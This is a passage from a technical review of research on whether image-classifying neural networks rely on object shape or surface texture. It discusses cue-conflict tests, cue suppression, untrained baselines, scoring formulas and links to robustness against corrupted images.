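With objects in random positions, the scores varied more between models but stayed above 50% at every size. Tartaglini and colleagues concluded that pixel overlap was not the source of the shape preference. That conclusion holds for the smaller objects, but the full-size ones had no room to move, so they were always aligned in the 100% condition. The α = 1 results in the table come from that condition, so overlap may have contributed to them.

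The third experiment came closest to the children's game because it used shapes and textures that did not belong to the categories the networks had learned. The researchers combined 16 simple shapes with 16 surface textures to make 256 pictures. Each picture had 15 possible shape matches and 15 possible texture matches, and the researchers tested the networks on all 256 × 15 × 15 = 57,600 triplets. The textures came from random patches, so even pictures with the same texture did not match pixel by pixel.

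Shape bias was generally lower than with the familiar objects. The researchers thought this could be because the simple silhouettes contain less information or because they look less like the training photographs. All the models favoured shape when the objects were small and centred, but most moved towards texture as the objects grew, and some had a texture bias at the largest sizes. DINO instead became more shape-biased with size, which the researchers could not explain. Placing the objects at random positions lowered the scores of every model except the trained ResNet-50, whose results hardly changed.

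The networks showed a robust preference for shape with familiar objects on a white background, but a weaker and less consistent one in the experiment most like the children's game. This matters for the paper's main claim that networks prefer shape when the test resembles the one for children.

### What an untrained network scores

The untrained ResNet-50s, which had random weights, showed a shape bias at every value of α. Tartaglini and colleagues called this "curious given its lack of training". These networks had learned nothing about objects or their names, so their scores can come only from the pictures, the architecture and the readout.

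A calculation without any network shows how the pictures alone could produce this result. Take a row of ten pixels on a white background, where white is 1. The anchor's object covers the first four pixels with stripes of 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5. The shape match covers the same four pixels with stripes of 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0. The texture match has the anchor's stripes but covers the third to the sixth pixel. With the raw pixels as the embedding, the cosine similarity to the anchor is 0.92 for the shape match and 0.81 for the texture match. The trial counts as a shape decision because the shape match shares all six of the anchor's white pixels, while the texture match shares only four.

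Overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because the untrained networks also stayed above 50% with smaller familiar objects in random positions. The object's area may also matter, because a knife leaves more of the frame white than a truck does, wherever it is placed, and ResNet-50 averages its final features over the whole frame. The untrained ResNet-50s scored close to 50% at every size when the shapes were unfamiliar and randomly positioned, which makes that version of the test the easiest to interpret.

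Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, had encountered the same problem. They trained small CNNs on coloured, textured polygons and found that an untrained network already had a shape bias if the texture was part of the colour image, so they supplied the texture as a separate input. The untrained network then chose the shape match in 38% of trials, the colour match in 42% and the texture match in 20%, where an even split would be 33% each. After training on six examples of each of eight shape-based categories, it chose shape 75% of the time. They could tell how much of that preference came from training because they had tested the network before training it.

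The starting point also affects how the older results on shape and colour should be interpreted. The networks that Ritter and colleagues tested began training at 0.448 on the laboratory photographs but at 0.593 on the white-background web pictures. This difference existed before the networks had learned much about objects, and it is nearly half of the final gap between the two sets.

A score of 50% is therefore the wrong baseline for many of these tests. Teney and Hartmann (2024) found in *Neural Redshift* that networks with random weights are strongly biased towards functions of a particular complexity, and that this bias depends on the components of the architecture. They did not study shape, but their result is another reason not to assume that an untrained network will score 50%.

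For ResNet-50, comparison with the untrained networks undermines the main conclusion. On familiar objects with a white background, the trained network's shape score was slightly above half, but the untrained networks scored well above half. ImageNet training had therefore moved the network towards texture, as Geirhos and colleagues had argued, even though its final score still favoured shape. With unfamiliar shapes, especially in random positions, the trained network made more shape decisions than the untrained ones, so the apparent effect of training depended on the stimulus set.

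Training replaces a network's random features instead of adding to them, so subtracting the untrained score does not isolate exactly what the network has learned. A trained and an untrained network could both score 70% for different reasons. But if they do both score 70%, the trained network's score is no evidence of a learned preference for shape.

### An unfair advantage or a drawn outline

One view is that the original pictures favoured texture over shape, and that removing the background corrects this. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that a CNN combines local evidence from the whole picture. If the cat fills 30% of the frame, the elephant texture in the other 70% supplies evidence for "elephant" and almost none for "cat". A network that weighted the two cues equally at every point would still answer "elephant".

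But at α = 1 the white layer also adds a sharp boundary exactly along the object's outline, where the original had elephant skin on both sides. The experimenter has therefore already separated the cat from its surroundings, which the network had to do itself in the original. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that difficulty with this separation could explain why networks respond differently from people, who favoured shape even with the texture everywhere. They also suggest that the response icons, which showed the shapes of the categories, may have encouraged people to answer by shape.

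Doshi and colleagues argue that removing the background should hardly affect a true measure of how well a network represents shape, because the object's shape stays the same. Yet removing it raised shape bias as much as training on stylised images did. They also built a test in which the same 16 square tiles form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another. ResNet-50 recognised both animals in 16.7% of the pairs, compared with 77.8% for EVA-CLIP, a vision transformer trained with images and text. Training on stylised images greatly raised shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. Shape bias can therefore rise because texture is weaker, without the network getting any better at representing how the parts of an object fit together.

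The fading experiment can't distinguish between the two accounts, because each step weakens the background texture and strengthens the outline at the same time. Filling the background with the texture of a third category would remove the elephant's advantage without adding a clean edge around the cat, but Tartaglini and colleagues faded the background only to white.

However, when Baker and colleagues filled cleanly outlined silhouettes with another object's texture, VGG-19 still tended to classify them by texture. Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the difference from the style-transfer results to what lies inside the outline. Style transfer keeps internal contours such as a cat's eyes, while filling a silhouette can erase them and add recognisable parts of the other object.

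The background inflated the texture bias in the original test, but the scores on white don't show that the networks normally rely on shape. The two cues still conflict at either end of the α scale, and *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that a test with conflicting cues doesn't establish how much ordinary recognition depends on each.

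## Removing a cue instead of setting two cues in conflict

Cue suppression is a test that weakens one cue in an ordinary photograph and measures how much accuracy falls. Burgert and colleagues used it to re-examine whether CNNs are biased towards texture. A standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when they broke up local shapes than when they smoothed away texture, so they concluded that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture. Two studies from 2026 also removed cues but reached the opposite conclusion. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much of each cue the tests remove and in what the researchers mean by shape.

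### Objections to the conflict pictures

Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to the cue conflict test of Geirhos and colleagues. One is that the texture cue also contains colours and pieces of contour, which style transfer carries over with the texture. When a boat is given the texture of chairs, for example, parts of the chairs' outlines may come with it. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives further examples of this imperfect separation.

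Another objection is that the texture covers the background as well as the object, a problem Tartaglini and colleagues had tried to correct by fading out the background. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) measured the effect using ResNet-50's own labels. The network's shape bias was 21.4% on the original pictures, 66.3% with everything outside the object masked, and 55.2% with a landscape behind the object. Most of the increase therefore doesn't require a plain background, although the object still stands out more clearly from a landscape than from its own texture.

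The remaining objection, which Tartaglini and colleagues had also raised, is that the outline icons people clicked may have steered them towards shape. The icons seem unlikely to account for most of the 95.9% of decisions that followed shape, but the original experiment doesn't show how much they contributed. Burgert and colleagues used written category names instead, but their experiment had no conflict pictures, so it doesn't measure the effect of the icons either.

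### Preference and reliance

Burgert and colleagues also think that a conflict test measures the wrong thing. It measures preference, which is the cue a network follows when two cues point to different labels. A network can prefer one cue and rely on the other, where reliance is how much its accuracy on ordinary pictures depends on a cue.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that matching texture adds 3 points to a label's score and matching shape adds 2. The network classifies 100 photographs. All show a clear outline, but only 40 show a clear texture, because the other objects are too far away or out of focus. The network gives the right label whenever that label has any points, so it gets all 100 right.

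| Test | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict pictures | 3 for the texture's label, 2 for the shape's label | Texture wins every time |
| Photographs without texture | 2 for the right label in all 100 | 100 right |
| Photographs without shape | 3 for the right label in 40, none in 60 | 40 right |

This network has a shape bias of 0% in the conflict test, since conflict pictures always contain a recognizable texture. Yet removing shape from ordinary photographs cuts its accuracy by 60%, while removing texture does not reduce it.

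Cue suppression can mislead too. If all 100 photographs had a legible texture, the network would still get every one right if either cue were removed. The test would then detect no reliance on either cue, even though the network was using both on every picture. A small drop in accuracy can mean that the network ignores the removed cue, or that the remaining cues are enough.

### How the suppression test worked

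The main test used 800 ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories. To suppress shape, the researchers cut each picture into a grid of squares and shuffled them. For what they called global shape suppression, they used a 3-by-3 grid with squares about 75 pixels wide, which breaks up the whole object but leaves large parts of it intact. For local shape suppression, they used a 6-by-6 grid with squares about 37 pixels wide, which cuts through the parts as well.

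A bilateral filter suppressed texture. It replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving more weight to those with a similar colour. Fur and brickwork become smooth, while sharp edges survive better than under an ordinary blur. Converting the pictures to greyscale removed the colour.

Each of the 20 participants saw only one version of every photograph, either the original or one of the four altered versions, so nobody could recognise an altered picture from having seen the original. Four people saw each version. The timing of each trial followed the 2019 experiment, but participants chose one of the 16 names or a button marked "not clear".

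The networks classified the same pictures. For each category, the readout added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet labels that belong to it, and an answer counted as correct only if the right category's total was above 0.5. The score was

retained accuracy = accuracy on altered pictures / accuracy on originals.

| | Texture suppressed | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Colour suppressed |
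|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.795 | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.867 | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.948 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent CNN | 0.925 | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.969 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 0.949 | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.984 |

Local shuffling reduced accuracy the most for people and for every network. The standard ResNet-50 retained the least accuracy in this table, but the same architecture retained more than twice as much when trained with a modern procedure. That procedure includes blanking out rectangles and pasting pieces of one photograph into another, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that training on such pictures may help a network classify shuffled ones.

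CLIP came closest to people in every condition except greyscale, where the CNN EfficientNet was slightly closer (0.987). The researchers suggest that CLIP's results may be due to its training on images with captions. But a vision transformer trained without captions retained 0.730 under local shuffling, so captions may explain only a little of the similarity.

The standard ResNet-50 lost slightly more accuracy from the texture filter than from the 3-by-3 shuffle. The case against a texture bias therefore depends on the local shape result.

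The readout affects the comparison with people. When the researchers accepted the most probable category even if its total was below 0.5, the order of the cues stayed the same for the three networks they checked, but ConvNeXtV2's retained accuracy under local shuffling rose from 0.647 to 0.748, almost the human figure.

The choice of photographs may also have affected the results. The researchers used the ones that a pretrained ResNet-50 classified most confidently, adding some by hand for airplanes, knives and ovens. A picture that a network classifies so confidently probably contains more evidence than the network needs, so it can lose a cue without the answer changing. Across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the average retained accuracy was 0.62 under the texture filter and 0.24 under local shuffling. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the categories, but the loss from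 the texture filter was 38%, compared with about 20% on the selected photographs. Some of that increase may be due to ImageNet's finer categories, since dog breeds with similar outlines can have different coats.

### Medical and aerial images

Removing a cue requires no conflict images, so researchers can use this method on datasets where style transfer would make little sense. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five medical datasets and five of high-resolution aerial and satellite images.

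Removing colour cost the networks a good deal of accuracy on most of the medical collections. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which are already grey. Smoothing the texture reduced accuracy moderately on images of tissue and blood cells, but had little effect on images of retinas and skin.

On the aerial photographs, the texture filter substantially reduced accuracy in all five collections, and greyscale conversion also reduced it. Many of the categories, such as fields and residential areas, are recognisable by a repeated pattern. Shuffling reduced accuracy less in both domains than it did on everyday photographs.

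Pretraining on ImageNet reduced the losses from suppressing texture or colour in aerial photographs by as much as 20%. The architecture was the same throughout, so these differences come from the pictures and the training. They are easier to interpret than a comparison between cues because each filter had the same settings in every domain. But the same filter may still remove more useful information from a photograph of farmland than from one of a dog.

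### How much of each cue the test removed

A comparison between texture and shape is fair only if the test removes similar amounts of both. Burgert and colleagues checked their alterations with two measures of each. The texture measures record how much brightness varies within small windows and how much of the picture is fine detail. The shape measures compare the edges in the altered picture with those at the same positions in the original. An unaltered picture scores 1 on all four measures, and the table gives the average of each pair.

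| Alteration | Texture remaining | Shape remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.521 | 0.796 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.349 | 0.662 |
| Shuffling on a 6-by-6 grid | 1.000 | 0.176 |

The filter left about 52% of the texture, while the shuffling left about 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on the two cues could lose more accuracy from shuffling because shuffling removes more of the shape than the filter removes of the texture.

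A rough calculation suggests that this inequality alone might not reverse the ranking. If accuracy fell in proportion to the amount removed, the standard ResNet-50 would lose about 43% of its accuracy without any texture (0.205 / 0.479) and 88% without any local shape (0.724 / 0.824). But there is no reason to expect a steady decline, since accuracy may stay high until the texture becomes unrecognisable and then drop abruptly.

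The two scales aren't comparable either. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* shows that moving a picture five pixels sideways sharply lowers the shape measures, though the object is still easy to recognise. Shuffling moves nearly everything, so it would score low even if every part remained recognisable. The formulas for the texture measures cap the result at 1, so they can't reflect any fine detail that shuffling adds at the joins between squares.

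Those joins affect the networks. In a control experiment, Burgert and colleagues copied the thin lines along the joins of a shuffled picture onto the unshuffled original. On an 8-by-8 grid, the lines reduced the standard ResNet-50's score to 0.540, compared with 0.069 for full shuffling. The ResNet-50 with modern training scored 0.554 with the lines and 0.344 with full shuffling, so the lines alone caused about two thirds of its loss. Burgert and colleagues note that the lines also interrupt some contours, and that shuffling always lowered scores more than the lines did. Even so, some of the apparent reliance on local shape is probably sensitivity to an unfamiliar grid.

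*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* tries to put both kinds of damage on one scale. It describes each picture by simple features computed without a neural network, then measures how far apart the categories lie compared with the spread inside each one:

J = scatter between categories / scatter within categories.

The damage from an alteration is 1 − J(altered) / J(original). If J falls from 2 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. At equal damage, all five CNNs in the study retained less accuracy under Gaussian blur than under a distortion that bends the picture smoothly. The study takes this as evidence that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape.

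The ranking may have reversed because the study changed the alterations, not because it added matching. It replaced shuffling with distortion, and the bilateral filter of the main 2025 test with Gaussian blur. In a pilot comparison without matching, ResNet-50 already retained less accuracy under blur (64.1%) than under distortion (72.3%), and three of the other four CNNs showed the same order. Smooth distortion creates no joins and tends to keep small details intact. Gaussian blur removes more texture than the bilateral filter, but it also softens contours. The study limits its conclusion to the alterations, models, pictures and simple features it used.

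Comparisons between people and networks avoid this difficulty. In the 2025 experiment, the networks classified the same shuffled pictures that the researchers had divided among the participants, so people's advantage over the standard ResNet-50 doesn't depend on how much shape the shuffling removed.

### Whether local shape is texture

Suppose a network recognises a bird by its eye and a few feathers, all within a 37-pixel square. Burgert and colleagues would classify much of this information as local shape. They define shape as the arrangement and contours of an object or its parts, and texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail.

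Geirhos and colleagues allowed a texture to contain small shapes, provided that the region looks much the same throughout, and their hypothesis contrasted textures with global shapes. That hypothesis is compatible with a network that depends on small details but keeps 83% of its accuracy when a 3-by-3 shuffle breaks up the whole object. Burgert and colleagues themselves suggest that the texture decisions in the conflict test may have reflected reliance on local shape.

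A network that ignores global shape would probably also fail the local shuffling test. One version of BagNet, which uses only patches of 33 by 33 pixels, reached 86.4% top-five accuracy on ImageNet, not far below ResNet-50. When an image is shuffled in 37-pixel squares, only 25 of every 1,369 patch positions (about 2%) avoid crossing a join, so shuffling would alter nearly every patch the network uses. The test would then show a strong reliance on local shape in a network that many researchers would cite as an example of recognition by texture.

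But the two terms aren't interchangeable. A surface that looks the same everywhere still looks much the same after its squares are shuffled. In the analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet categories, those that depended unusually little on local shape included zebra, corn, spider's web, guacamole and stone wall. If the standard ResNet-50 recognised most objects by surfaces like these, it should have kept much more than 28% of its accuracy after shuffling. The result is therefore evidence against recognition by uniform surface patterns alone, but it does not show that the network puts the details together into a whole object.

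Shading is another cue that researchers could classify differently. For *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026), Baker, Cutler and colleagues made 120,000 pictures of three-dimensional models with the wrong texture, some with shading and shadows and some without. Their results suggest that networks have a weaker texture bias when these cues are present. However, the cues helped networks most with standard views of an object and people most with unusual ones. They argue that people use shading to work out an object's form, whereas networks use it as one more surface cue.

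### Squares and circles

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, criticises both methods because the 2019 conflict pictures have texture in the background and cue suppression leaves traces of the cue it is supposed to remove. Kayyam prefers to confine the texture to the object, as Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) did, and used this approach to run both kinds of test on the same networks.

The pictures were 28 by 28 pixels, and the objects in them varied in size and position. During training, squares always had stripes and circles always had dots, so a network could learn the task from shape or pattern alone. Kayyam trained four kinds of network from scratch on 5,000 of these pictures, repeating each experiment ten times: an ordinary CNN; a vision transformer; a multilayer perceptron, which has no built-in tendency to combine neighbouring pixels; and a sparse CNN, which restricts the activity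 of its units to encourage the use of global features.

Kayyam then tested the networks in four conditions: both cues paired as in training, the pairing reversed (a dotted square, for instance), texture alone covering the whole picture, and shape alone with the texture neutralised. All the networks did almost perfectly with the familiar pairing. Their predictions followed texture when the pairing was reversed, and they were more accurate with texture alone than with shape alone. The sparse CNN made more use of shape, but that improvement did not extend to textured versions of two standard datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

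Kayyam concludes that the conflict and suppression methods agree, that the texture bias comes from the architecture, and that more data will not remove it. *Position*, the accompanying paper, attributes most evidence of a shape bias to local fragments in its abstract. Kayyam would therefore not accept the local shape result as evidence that CNNs recognise whole forms.

The experiment has a clear advantage over tests on ImageNet networks because both cues predicted the label perfectly, so a preference for texture must mean that the networks found texture easier to learn. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls this ease a cue's availability, and finds that it can outweigh how well the cue predicts the label. But availability depends on how the experimenter draws the cues. Stripes and dots recur all over an object, whereas a square and a circle of the same width differ only near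 the corners, in about 21% of the square's area. Fainter stripes, or two shapes as different as a cross and a ring, might change the result. The texture-only condition may also have favoured texture, because the texture filled the whole picture, four times the area it usually covers on a 14-pixel square.

A network trained on striped squares and dotted circles can always use texture, so it never needs to learn the shapes. It will therefore choose texture when the two cues conflict and do badly when only shape is left, so the two methods agree. They may not agree on ordinary photographs. In the example of the 100 photographs, they disagree because many objects have no recognizable texture.

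The case for an architectural cause is weaker still. If the multilayer perceptron also follows texture, convolution can't be the whole explanation. Geirhos and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 a strong shape bias by changing only its training images. Kayyam replies that this changes the network's behaviour but not its mechanism, so the texture bias returns when the data change. The experiment with squares and circles doesn't test that claim, because both cues predicted the label throughout training.

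The small experiment used pictures with 784 pixels (28 by 28), compared with 50,176 in the photographs of the 2025 test. Large pretrained networks also had to separate hundreds of categories, some with similar surfaces and others with similar outlines. The small experiment shows which cue a network learns when either is enough, but it provides little evidence about which cues a network has learned from millions of varied photographs.

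The two sides also interpret success on shuffled pictures differently. Kayyam considers it a fault that vision transformers still recognise pictures that shuffling has made meaningless to people. Burgert and colleagues treat CLIP's retained accuracy of 0.758 under local shuffling as a similarity to people, who retained 0.763. Since people could still recognise most of those pictures, the results from the 6-by-6 grid don't show which interpretation is right. A grid so fine that people couldn't recognise the pictures would be a better test, because a network that still succeeded would be using information that people don't.

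## How the scoring formula changes the ranking of models

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how many pictures a network recognised. A network that gives the shape's label for 8% of the conflict pictures and the texture's label for 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that gives those labels for 80% and 20%. The first network recognised neither cue in 90% of the pictures. Kim, Yoo and colleagues use this example in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, which proposes new pictures and a new score.

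The ratio can also reverse the order of two networks. Suppose network A gives the shape's label for 40% of the pictures and the texture's label for another 40%, while network B gives them for 30% and 5%. A recognises more shapes, but its shape bias is 50% and B's is 86%. *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which a network that makes a single correct shape decision and no texture decisions has a shape bias of 100%.

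They found a real example in an AlexNet with random weights, which had a shape bias of 46.6%. The trained AlexNet in the original study scored only 42.9%. The untrained network gave the shape's label for 5.75% of the pictures, slightly less than the 6.25% expected from guessing among 16 categories. Their remedy takes shape accuracy into account:

corrected shape bias = √(shape bias × shape accuracy).

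The correction lowers the untrained AlexNet's score to 0.164. The network with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy gets 0.25, and the one with 80% and 20% gets 0.80. But the corrected score can still rise even if shape recognition does not improve. If shape accuracy stays at 40% while texture accuracy falls from 40% to 10%, the score rises from 0.45 to 0.57. Across more than 100 trained models, Doshi and colleagues found that a higher shape bias came at least as much from weaker texture recognition as from better shape recognition. No model gave the shape's label for more than 52.5% of the pictures.

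Researchers still use the uncorrected ratio, but not all of them average it the same way. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) computes it for each category and reports the median. A network with shape biases of 10%, 20% and 90% in three categories would score 20% by the median and 40% by the mean.

### Which labels count

The usual readout ignores every ImageNet label outside the 16 categories of the test. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network whose top three labels for a picture are, in order, "rabbit", "cat" and "dog". Rabbits are not among the categories, so the readout records "cat", which counts as a shape decision if the picture has the outline of a cat. In the CNNs they tested, the restriction raised average accuracy on the old pictures from 4% to 20% for shape and from 21% to 30% for texture.

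People in the original experiment also had to choose one of 16 icons, and anyone who thought they saw a rabbit, which had no icon, had to click on something else. Removing the restriction only for networks would therefore make the comparison with people less fair, though it would be more appropriate in a study that compares networks only with each other.

### Separate pictures and a score based on ranks

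Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise both cues in the old pictures. They asked 22 people to name the shape and the texture in each picture, and 66 others to name the single cue in each of their new pictures. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two raters agree on 80% of pictures and would agree on 10% by chance, κ is 0.78.

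| | Agreement (κ) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old pictures, shape | 0.73 | 78% |
| Old pictures, texture | 0.29 | 42% |
| New pictures, shape | 0.98 | 99% |
| New pictures, texture | 0.80 | 87% |

The low figures for texture suggest that many of the old pictures do not present two equally clear cues. Style transfer may not be the only cause, since the shape may also distract people from a texture they could name on its own. This seems to have happened in the original study when people were trying to go by texture.

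The new set avoids this by putting the two cues in separate pictures. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten that they recognise mainly by surface, such as strawberry and brain coral. The researchers collected 300 photographs for each category. Software made the shape pictures by cutting out the object, blurring its surface and drawing the remaining contours in white on black. It made the texture pictures by rearranging patches taken from inside the object. The set has 6,000 pictures.

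The new score depends on where the network ranks the correct label among all 1,000 ImageNet labels. First place earns 1 point, second place 1/2, third place 1/3, and so on. The network's shape sensitivity is its average score on the shape pictures, and its texture sensitivity is its average score on the texture pictures.

Suppose a network ranks the right label first, second, fourth and hundredth for four shape pictures, and first, first, fifth and tenth for four texture pictures:

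shape sensitivity = (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/100) / 4 = 0.44

texture sensitivity = (1 + 1 + 1/5 + 1/10) / 4 = 0.575

shape preference = 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.575) = 43%.

Counting only first places would give accuracies of 25% and 50%, and a shape preference of 33%. The sensitivities and the 43% preference differ from these figures only because the formula gives credit for lower ranks. The amount of credit is also a choice. Here, dropping from first place to second lowers the score about as much as dropping from second to hundredth. The preference is still a ratio, so halving both sensitivities would leave it at 43%. The improvement comes from reporting the two sensitivities alongside it.

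ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one. The sensitivities in the paper's appendix (0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture) give 0.50 rather than 0.49, but both values mean that shape and texture are almost evenly balanced.

The results of the two tests differ even more for adversarially trained networks, which learn from pictures with small changes chosen to make them fail. Of the 32 ResNet-50s in the study, the one with the highest shape bias on the old pictures (74%), and so the most human-like by the old score, had undergone strong adversarial training. On the new pictures, it had the lowest shape sensitivity of the group, 0.43 compared with 0.56 for the ordinary network. Its texture sensitivity was also lower (0.50 compared with 0.57), so it was worse than the ordinary network at recognising either cue.

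Something similar happened when the researchers gradually reduced the numerical precision of ResNets from 32 bits to 2. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell, but shape preference on the old test rose. On the new test, shape preference and both sensitivities fell.

### Whether separate pictures measure preference

The new pictures each contain only one cue, instead of the two competing cues in the conflict pictures. Kim and colleagues argue that the new pictures still measure preference, and do so more precisely, because a network's failure to recognise one of two cues can no longer distort the result.

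The network described earlier adds 3 points to a label for matching texture and 2 for matching shape. It ranks the right label first when given only an outline (2 points) or only a texture (3 points). Both sensitivities are therefore 1 and its shape preference is 50%, although its shape bias in the conflict test was 0%. Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. Shape preference compares how well a network recognises each cue alone, so it is closer to a measure of ability than of preference.

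ResNet-50's even balance between shape and texture also depends on the categories. The balance means that the network recognises drawn hourglasses and clocks about as well as patches of strawberry and coral. Harder textures would have moved the score towards shape. The researchers chose the set partly by how well people and networks recognised the cues, so a score near 50% for an ordinary CNN partly reflects that choice. Differences between networks are more informative, since every network is tested on the same pictures.

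### Validating a test by expected results

To check the new test, Kim and colleagues sorted the 31 specially trained ResNet-50s into five groups and predicted how each group would differ from the ordinary ResNet-50. They expected four kinds of training to increase shape preference: stylised images, distorted textures, mixtures of several photographs, and contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same picture. They expected adversarial training to have no effect. The new test's results matched all five predictions. On the old test, training on stylised images had no significant effect, and all eight networks trained on mixed photographs scored below the ordinary network.

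This reasoning risks being circular. If researchers accept a test because it shows that stylised images increase shape preference, they can't then use the test as evidence of that effect. The risk is small where a prediction has independent support. For example, repainting a photograph makes its texture useless as a guide to the label, so it is reasonable to expect less reliance on texture.

The prediction about adversarial training is much less secure. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) note that adversarial attacks on ImageNet networks mostly alter fine detail, and that adversarially trained networks become almost insensitive to it. Since much of what people call texture is fine detail, such training could well weaken the texture cue. The finding of no effect also averages over 12 networks with different amounts of training. In the seven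 networks trained with one type of attack, shape preference was 55% after the weakest training and 46% after the strongest, though it did not fall steadily in between.

The match between predictions and results also depended on the categories. When the researchers used categories without a distinctive shape or surface, none of the four groups showed a significant increase in shape preference, and adversarial training did have a significant effect. They concluded that a reliable test needs distinctive categories. But someone who did not already know which result to expect would have had trouble deciding which set of categories gave the right one.

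BagNets provide a better check because they cannot compare distant parts of an outline, however they are trained. On the new pictures, shape sensitivity was 0.05, 0.10 and 0.24 for BagNets with patches 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide, and 0.56 for ResNet-50. The old test gave all three BagNets a shape bias between 5% and 7%, so it showed that they were weak at using shape but not how they differed.

### Two animals from the same sixteen tiles

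The animal test of Doshi and colleagues measures only whether a network can recognise an arrangement of parts, without the comparison with texture. They made the pictures with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until the picture matches a written description. They used two descriptions at once, such as a wolf and an elephant. At each step, the model estimated the noise in the picture using the wolf description. The software then rearranged the picture's 16 tiles, and the model estimated the noise again using the elephant description. The software moved the tiles of the second estimate back to their original positions and combined it with the first. The finished tiles form a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other.

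The test has 72 such pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal, and counts a pair only if the network names both animals correctly:

score = pairs with both animals right / all pairs.

A network that ignored the arrangement would give the same answer to both pictures in a pair. It could answer half of the individual pictures correctly, but it would score zero. Random guessing would score 1/81, or about 1.2%.

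Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. The best came close to people, who saw each picture for three quarters of a second. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor guide to the results:

| | ImageNet accuracy | Both animals right |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | 76.4% | 23.6% (17 of 72 pairs) |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained with images and text | 75.0% | 77.8% (56 of 72 pairs) |

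The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but a better grasp of arrangement may not explain all of it. ViT-B/16's readout was a trained ImageNet classifier, while SigLIP's compared each picture with written category names. The pictures also imitate black paint on a grey background, and SigLIP may have seen more paintings during training. Testing both networks on ordinary paintings of single animals in the same style would show how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity with that style.

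A network might also recognise the animals from new local patterns that form along the joins when the tiles are rearranged. The three BagNets named both animals in only one, two and four pairs respectively, so patterns up to 33 pixels wide are not enough. Larger patterns could still help, since each tile is 64 pixels wide.

Doshi and colleagues found more direct evidence in an experiment on the inner workings of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels that got 61% of the pairs right. The score dropped sharply when they let each patch in a middle layer exchange information only with its close neighbours, but hardly changed when they blocked the close neighbours and left the distant patches. DINOv2 therefore needs information from widely separated parts of the picture to do well on this test, as a test of arrangement should require.

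Like training on stylised images, adversarial training and a method that keeps only the most active units in each layer raised shape bias with little or no effect on the animal score. After the researchers corrected shape bias for accuracy, its correlation with the animal score across all the models was 0.64, so it accounted for about 41% of the variation in that score.

### Whether shape bias makes networks more robust

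Shape bias would matter to engineers if it predicted how well a network handles corrupted images. Geirhos and colleagues thought it did, reasoning that noise, rain or snow easily disturbs a texture but leaves the object's shape fairly stable. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) cites their result in proposing a training method for networks that must handle corrupted images.

The usual benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression. The corruption error measures a network's errors relative to AlexNet's, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. Geirhos and colleagues reported this score for four ResNet-50s. They also reported the shape bias of the first two in the table below, and Kim and colleagues later measured the shape bias of the other two on the same conflict pictures.

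| Training pictures | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 22% | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Stylised images only | 81% | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both | 37% | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both, then photographs | 23% | 76.7% | 73.8 |

The network with by far the highest shape bias had the highest corruption error. The last network had almost the same shape bias as the ordinary network but made fewer errors on corrupted pictures. If a higher shape bias were the reason for the improvement, the last network should not have improved.

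The stylised-only network misclassified 40% of clean photographs, compared with 24% for the ordinary network. Even so, it had a lower error on ten of the 15 corruptions, including all three kinds of noise. It did much worse on some of the others, such as changed brightness, where its error was 79.0 against 56.6 for the ordinary network. Both networks average near 77 because these differences largely cancel out, so whether shape bias appears to help depends on which corruptions a study includes.

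Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, compared networks with nearly equal clean accuracy. They trained versions of ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on 20 ImageNet categories. They trained most of the networks on altered pictures first and ordinary photographs later, and all reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs. If texture causes a network's fragility, training on edge drawings should help at least as much as training on stylised photographs, because the drawings have no texture.

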